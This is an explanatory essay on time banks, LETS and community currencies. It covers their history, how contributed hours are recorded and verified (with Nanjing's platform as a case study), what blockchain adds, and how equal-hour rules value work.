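# Time banks and community currencies: how unpaid contribution has been verified, valued and gamed

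## What time banks, local currencies and service credits are

Community currencies are units that people create and use alongside national money, usually within one town, network or organisation. They range from paper notes that local shops accept to ledgers of the hours neighbours spend helping one another. Many exist to reward badly paid or unpaid work, such as sitting with a housebound person or minding a friend's child. The simplest form is the time bank, in which a member who gives an hour of help earns a credit for an hour of help from any other member.

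Suppose a member spends an hour driving a neighbour to the doctor. The time bank's coordinator, who matches requests with offers and keeps the accounts, credits the driver with one hour and debits the neighbour one hour. The driver later spends the credit on an hour-long guitar lesson with another member, and the coordinator records that exchange too.

| Entry | Driver | Neighbour | Guitar teacher |
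|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the doctor, one hour | +1 | −1 | |
| Guitar lesson, one hour | −1 | | +1 |
| Balance | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The driver's balance is back at zero, and the neighbour owes an hour to the membership as a whole. The American law professor Edgar Cahn sets out this rule in *Rewarding the Work of Democracy*: a person who has received help repays it by helping someone else. In a barter deal, the neighbour would have had to know how to play the guitar. Nahas (2026), in *At the Glen Cove TimeBank, hours are the currency*, describes a similar real case in a small city on Long Island, New York. Phyllis Burnett, a retired safety specialist for a utility company, drives older residents to their doctors and looks forward to lessons in crochet and conversational Spanish from other members.

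### Four families of scheme

Time banks follow the equal-hour rule, under which every hour earns the same credit, whatever the work or skill. An hour of legal advice earns the same as an hour in a doctor's waiting room. Cahn adds that members cannot buy time credits or turn them into money, and that accepting help creates a moral debt that no court will enforce. Only work with a social purpose earns credits, and the sponsoring organisation decides what qualifies.

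Volunteers earn service credits by helping an organisation or public body, which lets them exchange the credits for services or benefits. Tzu Chi's *Creating an Age-friendly Society* describes one such scheme in New Taipei, Taiwan, where about 3,000 people have signed up since 2014 to help residents aged 65 and over. At first, volunteers could claim help in return only when they reached 65, but the city now lets volunteers of any age spend their hours on health classes. *The Potential of Time Banks to support Social Inclusion and Employability* (Boyle, 2014), a report for the European Commission's research centre, mentions schemes in which people spend credits on entry to sports clubs, training or food.

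In a local exchange trading system (LETS), members trade goods as well as services at prices they set themselves, usually in a unit equal to the national currency. LETS is a form of mutual credit, in which each payment credits one member and debits another, so all balances sum to zero, as in the time-bank example above. Michael Linton, who designed the first LETS, gave The Tyee (2006) the example of a new member who spends forty dollars. The buyer's balance goes to minus forty and the seller's to plus forty, so the buyer has issued money without asking a bank.

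A local currency is money used within one area or network, often as notes. The best-known American example, Ithaca HOURS, dates from 1991. Despite its name, it did not follow the equal-hour rule. Its founder, Paul Glover, set the value of one HOUR at an hour of basic labour or ten dollars, and professionals could charge several HOURS for an hour's work.

| | Unit | Who issues it | What backs it | What it buys |
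|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time bank | One hour of help, of any kind | The members, each time one helps another | Other members' willingness to help | An hour of help from any member |
| Service credit | Usually an hour of volunteering | The organisation or public body that runs the scheme | That body's promise, and its budget | Later care, classes, club entry, food |
| LETS | A local unit, usually equal to the national currency | The buyer, by going into debit | The members' commitment to trade in return | Members' goods and services, at agreed prices |
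| Local currency | A note or unit with a stated value in national money | A local organisation | Residents and businesses that accept it | Goods and services from whoever accepts it |

City governments often call their service-credit programmes time banks, so the column on backing is a better guide to a scheme's family than its name. A time-bank member who has saved fifty hours can spend them only if enough other members are still active and willing to help. A volunteer in a city programme has a claim on the city, which can raise taxes and hire carers to meet it but can also change the rules.

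### From labour notes to city programmes

Paying in hours is older than any of these families. Josiah Warren, an American individualist anarchist, opened the Cincinnati Time Store in May 1827 to test his belief that a price should reflect only the labour behind a product. He sold goods at cost plus a small markup and charged separately for his own time at the counter, which he measured with a dial, so customers learned to shop quickly. They could pay in labour notes, which were promises to work. Warren also put up boards where people advertised services they wanted or could offer, much as a coordinator's list does now. The shop was popular, but he closed it in 1830 to found colonies on the same principle. He had not found an objective way to compare an hour of pleasant work with an hour of hard or disagreeable work, and he left that to individual judgment.

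Robert Owen, the Welsh manufacturer and socialist, tried something similar on a larger scale. His National Equitable Labour Exchange, which operated in London from 1832 to 1834, issued notes for between one and eighty hours in return for goods. Warren and Owen both had to work out how many hours goods such as shoes were worth, a problem that time banks mostly avoid by trading in services.

In 1950 Teruko Mizushima, an Osaka housewife, proposed a "labour bank" in an essay for a newspaper contest. Miller (2008) recounts in *Both Borrowers and Lenders* that she had collapsed from exhaustion three months after her wedding, having done housework from five in the morning until midnight, and began to ask what right people had to time of their own. Inflation during and after the war gave her a second reason, because prices moved too fast for anyone to plan ahead, whereas an hour was a fixed unit.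 Her essay divided a woman's life into stages, some with too little time and some with time to spare. A woman could deposit help in the slack years and draw on it when she had a baby or when illness or old age left her in need. No copy of the essay is known to survive, but Mizushima repeated its argument in later books and lectures.

Mizushima's first version gave one to three points for a task, depending on its difficulty. By the time she founded the Volunteer Labour Bank in 1973, she had settled on one point for an hour of anything. Members had to give at least two hours a month to people outside the group, mostly at institutions for the elderly. Among themselves they exchanged help for cards marked "L", for labour and love. Most of the first members were housewives in their thirties and forties, and by 1979 the group had branches in every Japanese prefecture. Miller calls it the world's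 first time bank. Unlike the guitar-lesson example, it was meant more for saving than for quick exchange: a member who gave an hour at 35 was supposed to get one back at 75. The credit therefore works like a pension, and its value depends on whether there are members to provide the help later. The group shrank after Mizushima's death in 1996 and had just under 1,000 members by 2007.

From the 1980s, some Japanese groups that adopted the model paid their helpers a little cash as well as hours, which started a long argument over whether this was still volunteering. Takahata Kei'ichi, a retired Matsushita executive and former union leader, founded what is now the Nippon Active Life Club in 1994 to bring retired men into care work. *Daring to Take On Female Roles* (Miller, 2016) reports that in March 2009 the club had 139 branches and more than 26,500 members, who earned hours and no cash. Japanese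 schemes of this type are called *fureai kippu*, "ticket for a caring relationship", and admirers abroad often cite them. But according to *Japan's Fureai Kippu Time-banking in Elderly Care* (2012), little is known about their outcomes, and simplistic, optimistic generalisations have filled the gap.

Linton started the first LETS in early 1983 in the Comox Valley on Vancouver Island, Canada. Peace Magazine's *LETS creates community* puts unemployment there at around 25 per cent after the recession of 1982. Few people had dollars, but they had skills and goods that their neighbours wanted, and Linton's "green dollars" let them trade these. Context Institute's *The LETsystem* (1984) sets out the rules: every account began at zero, nobody had to trade, no balance bore interest, and any member could look up another's balance and turnover. The last rule was the main protection against members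 who spent heavily and gave nothing back. After a year the system had 450 members and a turnover of $10,000 a month.

Cahn, a former speechwriter for Robert Kennedy, developed his "time dollars" in the 1980s, when funding for American social programmes was shrinking. He thought an economy that runs on money alone leaves people idle while work needs doing. The idle people he listed were the unemployed, teenagers, retired people and people coming out of prison, who could help children who could not read and carers desperate for a break. In his view, money failed to connect these groups because the market put no price on the work or did not value the workers. He intended time credits to reward work in the "core economy", the economist Neva Goodwin's term for household, neighbourhood and civil society. He also wanted credits to reward civic work, and described time banking as a currency for labour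 "that the market does not value".

When Cahn worked on the idea at the London School of Economics, the main objection was that members would have no incentive to take part, because an hour of work buys exactly an hour of someone else's and they get out only what they put in. Cahn answered that a credit gives the helper recognition as well as some purchasing power. This is plausible, and it explains why people join schemes whose credits they hardly need, but it also weakens the case for the credit as a form of pay. If recognition draws people in, some of them would have helped for a thank-you, and the credits have produced little that the community would not have had without them. Cahn offers no measurement that would settle the point, and he concedes that the evidence for one effect he hoped for, higher voter turnout, is only anecdotal.

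The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, had put $1.2 million into trials in the care of older people by 1990. Britain's first time bank opened in Stroud in 1998. Thousands of residents and some 500 businesses traded millions of dollars' worth of Ithaca HOURS, a local currency, before its use faded.

Neighbourhood time banks existed in China before 2008, when Miller wrote about them, but city governments have driven their recent growth. China Development Brief's *Ministry of Civil Affairs proclaims support for “time banks”* explains that people look after the elderly when they are newly retired and later exchange the hours for an equal amount of free care. According to Sixth Tone, the Shanghai subdistrict of Hongqiao began a trial in 2019, and the municipal government extended the pilot to more districts the following year. Volunteers in the city can earn up to two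 coins per visit (Beijing Review, 2021). Two years into the Hongqiao trial, only 164 people had registered, and the subdistrict's deputy director said that some residents preferred to manage on their own.

### How many schemes there are

Nahas counted roughly 500 time banks in the United States in June 2026 and more than 1,000 worldwide. A time bank can be tiny. Glen Cove's has 25 members, most of them over 65, and lost momentum when the pandemic halted exchanges a few months after its launch.

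Timebanking UK, the national membership body, publishes fuller figures. In October 2026 its website showed 26,065 members, about one British resident in 2,600, and 4,457 participating organisations. It also showed 6,848,667 hours exchanged to date over 353,343 completed exchanges, an average of more than 19 hours each. Favours such as a drive to the doctor take far less time, so many of the entries probably record blocks of hours or group projects. The hours total is therefore a poor guide to the number of favours between neighbours.

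### What such schemes can test

In most countries, what people get depends mainly on their wages, with pensions and benefits for those who cannot earn. If AI came to do most paid work, some other rule would have to replace wages. One candidate is contribution. People who care for others, teach or look after a neighbourhood would earn a claim on goods, or a higher standing, once somebody had checked that they did the work. Time banks and similar schemes are the closest thing to a trial of this idea. For decades they have had to record unpaid work, value it, deal with members who cheat, and persuade people to take part.

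None of these schemes, though, had to provide anyone's living. Members of the Nippon Active Life Club are mostly retired. Mizushima's first recruits were mostly housewives, whose households presumably lived on a husband's wage. The Comox Valley comes closest to an economy where people could no longer rely on wages, but even there a turnover of $10,000 a month among 450 members meant about $22 each, too little to live on.

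This affects how well each kind of evidence applies to a system that people would depend on for a living. Someone who invents an hour in a time bank gains a crochet lesson, so a low rate of fraud there is weak evidence about a system in which the same false entry would pay the rent. Low take-up misleads in the other direction, because people who already have an income can ignore a credit that they might queue for if they had nothing else. Members are also unusual. Cahn says that they see joining as taking a stand about value, and many people who had no choice about joining would not see it that way.

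Setting prices is a less obvious difficulty. The green dollar was worth one Canadian dollar and the Ithaca HOUR ten US dollars, so anyone unsure what to charge could check what the job paid outside the scheme. Without outside wages as a guide, only the equal-hour schemes would still have a way to set prices, and they value an hour of a surgeon's work the same as an hour of a dog-walker's.

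## How a contributed hour is recorded and verified

Anyone who gives income or standing in return for contribution has to know that the contribution took place. An hour of help is hard to check because it is over before anyone looks at the record. After a drive to the doctor, for example, the only evidence is a ledger entry and the word of the two people who were in the car.

### From request to posted credit

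The drive reaches the ledger in six steps:

1. Request: the neighbour asks for a lift, by phone, on a website or in an app.
2. Match: a coordinator or a program offers the job, and the driver accepts it.
3. Service: the driver takes the neighbour to the doctor.
4. Log: somebody writes down who helped whom, and for how long.
5. Confirmation: somebody other than the driver agrees that the entry is right.
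6. Posting: the ledger credits the driver and, in a time bank, debits the neighbour.

Members often skip the early steps, which leaves the scheme with less evidence. If the neighbour asks for the lift over the garden fence, the coordinator first hears of the drive when the driver reports it, and has no earlier request to check the report against. A request posted on Monday for a lift on Tuesday is harder to invent afterwards.

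A complete check would establish five facts: that the people named in the entry own the accounts (identity), that the helper turned up (presence), stayed as long as the entry states (duration) and did the job properly (quality), and that the person helped needed the help (need). Need matters most when public money backs the credits.

In an ordinary time bank, people spend their own hours on the help they receive, so they have a reason not to order help they don't want or confirm help they didn't get. City schemes weaken that reason. Nanjing, in eastern China, issues free hours to older people in priority groups, and the city government's *Notice on Further Improving the City's Elderly-Care "Time Bank" System* (2022) required officials to check that these people still qualified. Someone spending free hours loses little by confirming a visit that was too short or never happened.

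### Four methods of checking

Under self-report, the helper records the hours and the scheme accepts them without checking. This takes almost no effort to run and can capture help that nobody arranged in advance. But the only evidence is a claim by the person who gains from it, which doesn't establish whether they were there, how long they helped, how well they did it or whether the help was needed. That may be good enough when a false hour can only be exchanged for something minor, such as a crochet lesson.

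With recipient confirmation, the person who was helped confirms the service before the credit goes through. Recipients know better than anyone whether the helper came and whether the work was any good. They are less reliable on how long it took, because people round the time. Some cannot remember the visit, or depend on the helper too much to complain. The method fails completely when two members collude to record help that neither gave.

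Krabbe's *Building Trust* (2015) describes how a small exchange with the equal-hour rule developed its safeguards. Krabbe was a member of the exchange, Community Exchange North-West Tasmania in Australia, which grew from four members in December 2012 to 154 a year later. Neither of the two problems Krabbe recounts involved a claim for hours that were never worked. Some members disagreed about what one had promised the other, so the exchange recommended that both sides agree by email on the hourly rate, any costs in money and the instructions before the work began. Such an email is good evidence that the recipient wanted the job, but no evidence that anyone did it.

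The other problem was two traders who had run up a large debit in a different exchange and left without making a reasonable attempt to work it off. The Tasmanian group warned them and then removed them. It also set a debit limit, beyond which a member can earn but not spend. But the group still relied on its members to ensure that each entry was true. Its plans for regular feedback from 2015 and a "reputation currency" from 2016 would have given them more information to judge by, and Krabbe calls both largely untried elsewhere.

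A paid coordinator knows the households and can tell whether a request is plausible, notice when a member's hours look odd, and phone the neighbour afterwards. In China, the Zhengzhou Civil Affairs Bureau's *Implementation Measures for Elderly-Care Time Banks* (2021) require similar checks. Call-centre staff vet each request before posting it, and a volunteer organisation follows the service through and calls the older person back. When the software is down, staff keep paper logs and enter them later.

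A coordinator can still confirm that a volunteer was present, and for how long, only by asking. Anyone who controls the request, the log and the call-back could also forge all three. Zhengzhou seems to have anticipated this, since its penalties for cheating, which include exposure in the media, apply to time-bank staff as well as volunteers.

A state platform relies on official records instead of a coordinator's personal knowledge of the participants. It can match a volunteer's name to an identity number and an older person to a disability assessment, which no neighbourhood group could do. It has much less information about what happens in the older person's home.

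| | Identity | Presence | Duration | Quality | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The name on the account | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Recipient confirmation | Two members vouch for each other | Two people's word | Two people's word, often rounded | Recipient's opinion | Strong if the help costs the recipient a credit |
| Paid coordinator | Strong if the coordinator has met both | A call afterwards | Compared with similar jobs | A call afterwards | Strong, from knowing the household |
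| State platform | Strong, from official records | Location data from a phone | Time stamps and task limits | Star ratings | Age, income and disability records |

Most working schemes combine several of these, and Nanjing's combines all four.

### One order in Nanjing

Nanjing's scheme went online in 2019, and the city renamed it a "mutual-assistance time platform" in 2023. Nanjing Daily's *94,000 Registered Volunteers, 920,000 Stored Hours* (2026) lists 94,000 volunteers, 1.47 million completed orders, 920,000 stored hours and more than 1,300 local sites as of June 2026. By November the platform had over 95,000 volunteers, more than 300,000 people registered for help and 38 kinds of service, according to Ziniu News's *One Less Hurdle for Older People on the Way to the Doctor* (2026).

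The public *Data Management Specification* (Nanjing Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), which took effect in December 2024, lists every field the platform stores.

| Stage | What the platform stores | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Name, identity number, flags for a criminal or bad-credit record | The volunteer, with checks against official data |
| Request | Task, address, time of posting | The older person, someone acting for them, or a local site |
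| Match | Time of acceptance | The volunteer |
| Service | Start and end times | The volunteer's phone |
| Credit | Hours earned | The software, from the type of task |
| Rating | One to five stars each way, if given | Both people |
| Confirmation | Time of confirmation | The older person, or the software after five days |
| Posting | Hours added or deducted, earlier balance, reason code | The software |

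In October 2026 a second-year student at Nanjing Normal University took one such order. *Time Banks Urgently Need the Rule of Law to Back Credit Across Time* (Legal Daily, 2026) gives her the pseudonym Jiang Xinlei. She had registered because the hours count towards a social-practice requirement of her degree, and she had to pass an online test before starting. She does not cook and does not dare to handle medicines, so she accepts only requests for help with smartphones.

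On her third visit to Wang, an 82-year-old client who could not tell a tap from a long press, Jiang moved one icon to the middle of the screen so that a single tap would call Wang's daughter. Mother and daughter talked for more than half an hour. Jiang then tapped "end", and the system recorded two hours, which brought Jiang's balance to 86.

The two hours Jiang received are odd, because the 2024 standard lists a maximum time for each task and none is more than an hour. It allows up to half an hour for delivering a meal, 45 minutes for housework and one hour for a smartphone lesson. She should therefore have received one hour, however long she stayed.

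A change in the rule would explain the second hour, but neither Legal Daily nor Ziniu News mentions one, and the platform has 38 services, the same number as the 2024 list. The list is in an annex marked as informative, so the city can probably set other limits in the software without amending the standard. Jiang may also have completed two orders in one visit, or the reporter may have described the rule loosely, since the article also says that one hour of service earns one coin. An outsider with both the published limits and an account of the visit still cannot work out why the student received that amount, which is a defect in a system meant to keep her balance for decades.

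Judging by the totals, short credits seem to be normal. Dividing 920,000 stored hours by 1.47 million orders gives about 38 minutes an order, assuming "stored" covers all hours ever earned. If every order earned either half an hour or a full hour, roughly three in four would be half-hour jobs, so two-hour credits must be rare.

Start and end times come from the volunteer's own phone, so the limits cap what someone can earn by tapping "end" late, whether by accident or on purpose. But a patient helper who stays past the limit earns nothing for the extra time, so in effect the city credits the task rather than the time spent.

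#### When the older person says nothing

Once Jiang has finished, Wang can confirm the order and give a rating. If she does nothing for 120 hours, the platform confirms it for her. This rule could decide many cases, because people who need lessons in tapping an icon are unlikely to open an app and approve an order. Without it, volunteers would lose genuine hours whenever they helped someone forgetful or ill, and would learn to avoid those clients. But the rule treats silence as evidence that the work was done, and the people most likely to stay silent are those least able to object.

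Default confirmation is a greater weakness because another person may also register the older resident, and a local site may place the order for them. A visit could then go from request to posted credit without the older person touching a phone. The city has good reasons for each permission, but together they mean that some clients no longer confirm their own visits, and verification depends entirely on the checks that officials run afterwards. The published totals don't include the share of orders that the software confirms by default, which would show how often this happens.

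Star ratings add little verification. Both sides rate each other, and an older person who wants the same volunteer back next week has reason to rate generously. Under the 2024 standard, the ratings could also be used to build a credit score for volunteers and recipients, which would make honesty riskier for both.

#### Checks after the event

The general office's 2022 notice set out the later checks, including a better tool for comparing volunteers' location tracks, due that September. A track can reveal that an order was marked "completed" from the other side of the city, but it cannot show whether a lesson took place or whether a friend was carrying the volunteer's phone. The order fields in the 2024 standard include the service address but no location readings, so any tracks the city uses are not part of that record. The notice also called for call-backs to users and for voice confirmation,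 a sensible addition for people who find speaking easier than using a touchscreen.

City and district officials also sample orders to check that they are genuine. The notice gives no sampling rate, but if officials check a share *s* of orders at random, a volunteer who invents *n* orders has a chance of 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* of having at least one checked. At a rate of 2 per cent, someone with five false orders has about a one-in-ten chance of a check, while someone with fifty has nearly a two-in-three chance. Spot checks are therefore more likely to catch habitual cheats than occasional ones, most of whom they miss. The official must also recognise a false order when checking it, which a cooperative recipient can prevent.

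Districts also check the platform's orders against subsidised home care. Nanjing pays care providers to visit older people at home, and without this check a single visit could earn both a public subsidy and a time credit. Star ratings and time stamps cannot show whether someone has already paid for the work. If a visit did not take place or already counts towards a subsidy, the district cancels the order, notes the circumstances and takes back the hours. Officials can freeze or permanently close the account of a person who records false services, depending on how serious the case is.

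The platform's ledger has separate codes for revoked and cancelled orders, so the city could count both. The June 2026 totals do not include a cancellation rate, which would be the best available measure of how much false recording the checks find.

### What a blockchain adds

The city has also put the records on a blockchain, a list of entries grouped into blocks. Each block carries a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes the fingerprint of its block, which then no longer matches the copy in the next block. Several computers, called nodes, hold the whole list, so a forger would also have to alter most of the copies. An official corrects a mistake by adding a new entry that reverses the old one, which stays visible.

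This suits a scheme in which people wait a long time to use their hours. Jiang cannot draw on hers herself until she is 60 unless she becomes disabled, and over nearly forty years many officials will have access to the database. A record that none of them can quietly rewrite is useful to her, but how useful depends on who runs the nodes. In Nanjing all the data sit on the city government's own cloud service, so the arrangement protects better against a dishonest clerk than against a city that wants to change the record. Photographs and documents stay in an ordinary database outside the chain.

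To guard against data loss, the 2024 standard also requires the platform to keep two synchronised databases, make a backup at least once a week, and lose no more than an hour's worth of core records in a failure.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Trustworthy and Safe Communities on a Blockchain-Enabled Social Credits System*, argued that time banks suffer because residents do not trust people who live a block away, and that a blockchain would solve this "perfectly". In the follow-up, *Enhance Generalized Exchange Economy Using Blockchain*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019) sketched a time bank with no central server. If Kevin mows Angela's lawn, the program adds the transaction to the chain, and every member's computer keeps a copy. A smart contract, a program stored on the chain that applies fixed rules, uses credit scores, reputation and past activity to determine who may trade.

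The computers agree that the entry exists, where it falls in the order of entries and whether it meets the contract's rules, but nothing in the design establishes that Kevin mowed the lawn. If he and Angela invent the job, every computer will store the false entry. The contract's filters do not help much because they rely on earlier entries, so a member who has recorded ten false jobs has a better history than a newcomer who has done one real one.

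Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rating may not reflect the quality of the work. In their example, Jenny cleans Mike's house for an hour, and Mike might mark her down merely because he dislikes the way she talks. They proposed an algorithm that would calculate fairer scores from a large number of ratings, but had not yet written it. Averaging may reduce the effect of one unfair rating, but it does not correct ratings that are biased in the same direction, such as those from clients who are afraid of losing their helper.

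Confirmation that an hour was worked has to come from outside the blockchain, from the recipient, a member of staff or a sensor, and the same four methods are available with or without one. This is why Nanjing still needs call-backs and spot checks. In a neighbourhood time bank, where the coordinator keeps the accounts and nobody is tempted to alter old entries, a blockchain prevents a problem that hardly arises.

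### What checking costs

Time banks need staff to make the calls and help people register. The Nanjing notice requires each local site to have full-time or part-time staff, with districts paying for the work by buying services from the organisations that host the sites. Similarly, the Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *Administrative Measures* (2025) for the city's time-credit project make districts responsible for premises, staff and funds. Street-level sites in Shanghai's Putuo district help volunteers with real-name registration and review, according to the Putuo District Civil Affairs Bureau.

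Nanjing's scheme recorded 920,000 hours across 1,300 sites in nearly seven years, or about two hours of help per site per week. The true figure is somewhat higher because many sites opened after 2019. A site whose staff spend more time than that on the scheme uses more paid time than the volunteer time it records. Staff who register a lonely resident do some good even if no order follows, but there is still little room for paid time spent on checking. A five-minute call after every order would have taken about 122,000 hours, or 13 per cent of all the time stored, so it is easy to see why a city would prefer to check a sample.

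The coordinator of a small time bank has the same problem without a city budget. If 25 members, the number at Glen Cove, each give an hour a month, a coordinator working one day a week spends about 35 hours a month supporting 25 hours of help. Grants have covered such costs in some schemes. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded the American trials, and the Tasmanian exchange began in 2011 with money from the state's training agency. When a grant ends, time credits can't easily replace the coordinator's wage because they can't be used to pay rent. A group that loses its coordinator can go on trading, but it has to rely on self-report and recipient confirmation, with nobody to phone members and ask how a visit went.

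Money is a constraint for larger Chinese schemes too. The *China Time Bank Development Research Report* (2021), from Peking University's Institute of Population Research, lists weak management, difficulty obtaining resources and patchy use of digital tools among the main problems.

Software saves some of the labour of verification but reduces privacy. To check a smartphone lesson, Nanjing's platform stores both people's names, identity numbers and phone numbers, the address, the times and the ratings. It also records each older person's category, such as someone over 80 who lives apart from their children, or a disabled person in a household on income support. This information would be very useful to a fraudster. The city requires identity numbers, phone numbers and the digits in addresses to be encrypted, but not names, neighbourhoods or categories. Technicians who handle live data must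 sign confidentiality agreements.

In the design by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, every member would hold the full history of who had helped whom. Xu and colleagues rely on anonymity to protect people, but an account number hides little from neighbours who can see who mows Angela's lawn. Xu and colleagues also list conviction records among the data a contract might check before one member cleans another's house.

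Volunteers can currently avoid these checks by not volunteering, and Nanjing asks for their informed and explicit consent before it uses other departments' records. If credits paid for food and rent, a person with no other income could hardly refuse consent, and the checks would have to be stricter because the reward for lying would be larger.

### Help that never reaches the ledger

Checks of this kind look for hours that nobody worked, but in small time banks members also help each other without recording it. A driver who takes the same neighbour to the clinic every Tuesday may stop reporting it once the two are friends. Logging is a chore, and the credit is worth little to someone who already has more than they can spend. Reporting the drive also puts the neighbour an hour further into debt, which gives a kind member a reason not to report it. Lin and colleagues cite research which found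 that the idea of a "bank" had failed to encourage neighbourly exchange, and keeping accounts could easily feel out of place between friends.

Help missing from a time bank's ledger can be detected only when another source describes it. A Nanjing Daily article about the city's large scheme gives an example. Xia Guoying, an 81-year-old volunteer, joined in 2020 and by June 2026 had completed 450 orders for 156 older people, for which she had 375 hours. That is fewer than three orders per person. Yet one of them, a neighbour in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, thanks Xia in the article for visiting her every day. Fifteen months of daily visits to this neighbour alone would account for more than 450 orders. Unless "every day" was a figure of speech, most of these visits are not in the record.

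One case cannot show how often hours go unrecorded, especially when it comes from an article celebrating volunteers, which will feature someone unusually devoted. It does suggest which hours are missed. A meal delivery is easy to record as an order because it has a beginning and an end. Dropping in with a box of dumplings to see whether a neighbour seems confused is harder to record, although Xia's familiarity with her neighbour led to the diagnosis. Coordinators can recover some of these hours by asking members each month what they have done, but the resulting entries are vaguer. Fewer hours would probably go unrecorded if members relied on credits for a living, because they would then report every favour they could.

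Zhengzhou's time-bank rules in principle exclude help that an older person's family is obliged to give. Such help would be almost impossible to verify anyway, since the only witnesses are relatives who would share the benefit. The same rules encourage close relatives of disabled older people to train as volunteers and care for others. Two daughters who cared for each other's mothers would therefore both earn hours, though neither would earn any for looking after her own.

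## What an hour of help is worth

Once a scheme has established that someone helped for an hour, it has to decide how much to credit. Time banks credit every hour equally, while members of a LETS agree a price for each job. Some local currencies tie the hour to a sum of money, as Ithaca HOURS did at ten dollars. A scheme can also credit a standard time for each task, however long the helper takes. Nanjing's time limits have a similar effect, since helpers who stay past them earn no extra credit. Points can also be weighted by skill or strain, as in Mizushima's first plan.

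How an hour is valued matters most between people whose paid work pays very differently, such as a lawyer who could earn $60 an hour and a dog walker who could earn $15.

| Rule | Hours of dog walking that an hour of legal advice buys | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | One | The founders, once |
| Agreed prices | Four, if both members go by outside wages | The two members |
| Hour pegged to money | Four, if the lawyer charges her full rate | The labour market, through the peg |
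| Standard time per task | One, if the list allows an hour for each job | Whoever writes the list |
| Weighted points | Three, if law earns three points and dog walking one | Whoever sets the weights |

When members agree prices themselves or the currency is pegged to money, outside wage gaps tend to reappear inside the scheme. Outside wages affect even time banks when they trade with other groups. The Community Exchange System, an international network of exchanges, converts between its member groups' currencies at rates that follow national average hourly wages.

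### The case for equal hours

Cahn defends the equal-hour rule as a rejection of market price as the sole measure of value. A time bank that copied market prices would also put a low value on the work he wants done. He is just as concerned with people who usually receive help. A social agency may know clients only by their problems, whereas a time bank asks what they can do. One coordinator he quotes counts talking and listening as skills. Equal hours also let anybody repay the help they receive. Someone who has had an hour of legal advice can repay it with an hour of company for another member, while market prices might require four hours.

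Founders of time banks give similar reasons. For *Beyond Longevity*, Xu, Sellers and colleagues (2024) interviewed founders and coordinators of 23 American time banks. One founder started the Kola Nut Time Bank in a mostly Black, low-income part of Chicago where, he said, "people's time is valued very differently".

Another argument is based on fairness between citizens. *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020) compares time to votes because everybody has the same amount, but hours come in smaller units and are easier to exchange. Hours are also a steadier measure than goods, whose prices and labour content change as tastes shift and machines take over production. Nobody can earn more than 24 credits in a day, so an hour-based currency limits how far one person can get ahead of another.

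However, people don't have equal amounts of spare time. A nurse with two jobs and small children may have two free hours a week, while a retired accountant may have thirty. The equal-hour rule removes the advantage of a high wage, but people with more free time can still earn more credits. This would matter a great deal if credits paid for more than favours.

The rule also takes no account of how much good an hour does. *How Does TimeBanking Work*, a guide from the American umbrella body TimeBanks.org, gives the example of an hour spent reading a story to one listener, which earns the same as an hour spent planting a garden that several people will use.

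### The lawyer and the dog walker

Suppose the two members swap one hour each, and each could have sold that hour instead. The lawyer gives up $60 and receives a dog walk that would have cost her $15, so she is $45 worse off. The dog walker gives up $15 and receives advice that would have cost him $60, so he gains the $45 she loses, and the swap produces no net gain at market prices.

The lawyer may still enjoy it. Let *w* be what a member's hour would earn outside, *p* the market price of the hour they get back, and *h* the value they put on the helping itself, in dollars. The swap is worthwhile for a member if

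*p* + *h* ≥ *w*, or *h* ≥ *w* − *p*.

For the lawyer, *h* must be at least $60 − $15 = $45, so she has to value the company, the thanks or the principle at no less than three times the price of the dog walk. The dog walker's threshold is −$45, so he would gain from the exchange even if he rather disliked the work.

Cahn's argument that a credit also brings recognition amounts to claiming that *h* is large. It has to be large for the lawyer, because she gets back only a quarter of what she put in.

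The calculation changes if the lawyer could not have sold the hour. On a Sunday afternoon with no clients, she gives up only rest. If she values that rest at $10, she gains $5 from the swap, even without any pleasure in helping. Retired and unemployed members are in this position all week, so the equal-hour rule suits them better than it suits busy people.

The dog walker's gain may also be smaller than it looks, because he might never have paid $60 for the advice. If it is worth $25 to him, he gains only $10, and the pair are together $35 worse off before either counts the pleasure of helping. Economists object to this waste more than to the transfer, since people who can trade an hour of dog walking for an hour of a lawyer's time use lawyers for questions that don't need one. In the 1980s the economist Frank Fisher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted distortions like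 those that had crippled the Soviet economy. That is a harsh criticism of schemes in which a few hundred people trade a few hours a month, but it would be a fair one of a system that allocated most of a country's services.

The lawyer could also stay in the time bank but stop offering legal work. An hour of gardening earns the same credit as an hour of law, so if she likes gardening she can offer that and keep her legal work for paying clients. The theory therefore predicts a shortage of work that pays well outside the time bank, such as law, dentistry and plumbing. It also predicts a shortage of tiring or unpleasant work, because the credit includes nothing extra for the strain. Lessons, company and other things people like doing should be plentiful.

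### Which services run short

Shih, Bellotti and colleagues (2015), in *Unequal time for unequal value*, analysed 33,000 completed exchanges from the three largest time banks in hOurworld, an American network, and surveyed 446 members of more than 120 of its time banks. They concluded that equal pay for equal time causes tension between members who join for practical benefits and those who join out of idealism or altruism. They recommended that future systems offer different rewards to suit different motives.

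This fits the lawyer's calculation, in which someone with a large *h* is content and someone counting dollars is not. But members can resent a rule even when no skill is in short supply, so a researcher looking for shortages has to ask what members wanted and could not get.

Collom (2007), in *The Motivations, Engagement, Satisfaction, Outcomes, and Demographics of Time Bank Participants*, asked members of an American time bank about this, and 233 of the 505 responded. Among those who answered, 38.5 per cent wanted a service that had not been available. Eight people named home repair, six housekeeping, five car repair, five dental work and four yard work. The theory predicts these shortages, since repairs and dentistry pay well outside the time bank, and cleaning and yard work are tiring. The numbers are small, though, and dentistry is a poor test because a dentist needs a licence and a surgery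 whatever the rate of credit.

The same members rated the range of goods and services highest of fifteen features of the time bank, with 61 per cent satisfied "to a great extent". This may partly reflect selection, because people who found nothing they wanted had probably left before the survey. Those who stayed may also have adjusted their expectations to what was available.

Collom compared why members joined the time bank with what they got from it. On a scale from one to four, members gave an average of 3.36 to getting needed goods or services they could not afford as a reason for joining, but only 2.34 to the time bank's success in providing them. Learning new skills from other members rose from 2.73 as a reason to 2.90 as a result. So the time bank did better than expected at lessons, which people enjoy giving, and worse at things that are expensive elsewhere. These gaps are approximate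 because members were recalling their reasons for joining, in some cases years later. Lack of time may also have contributed, since most members said they were too busy to take part more.

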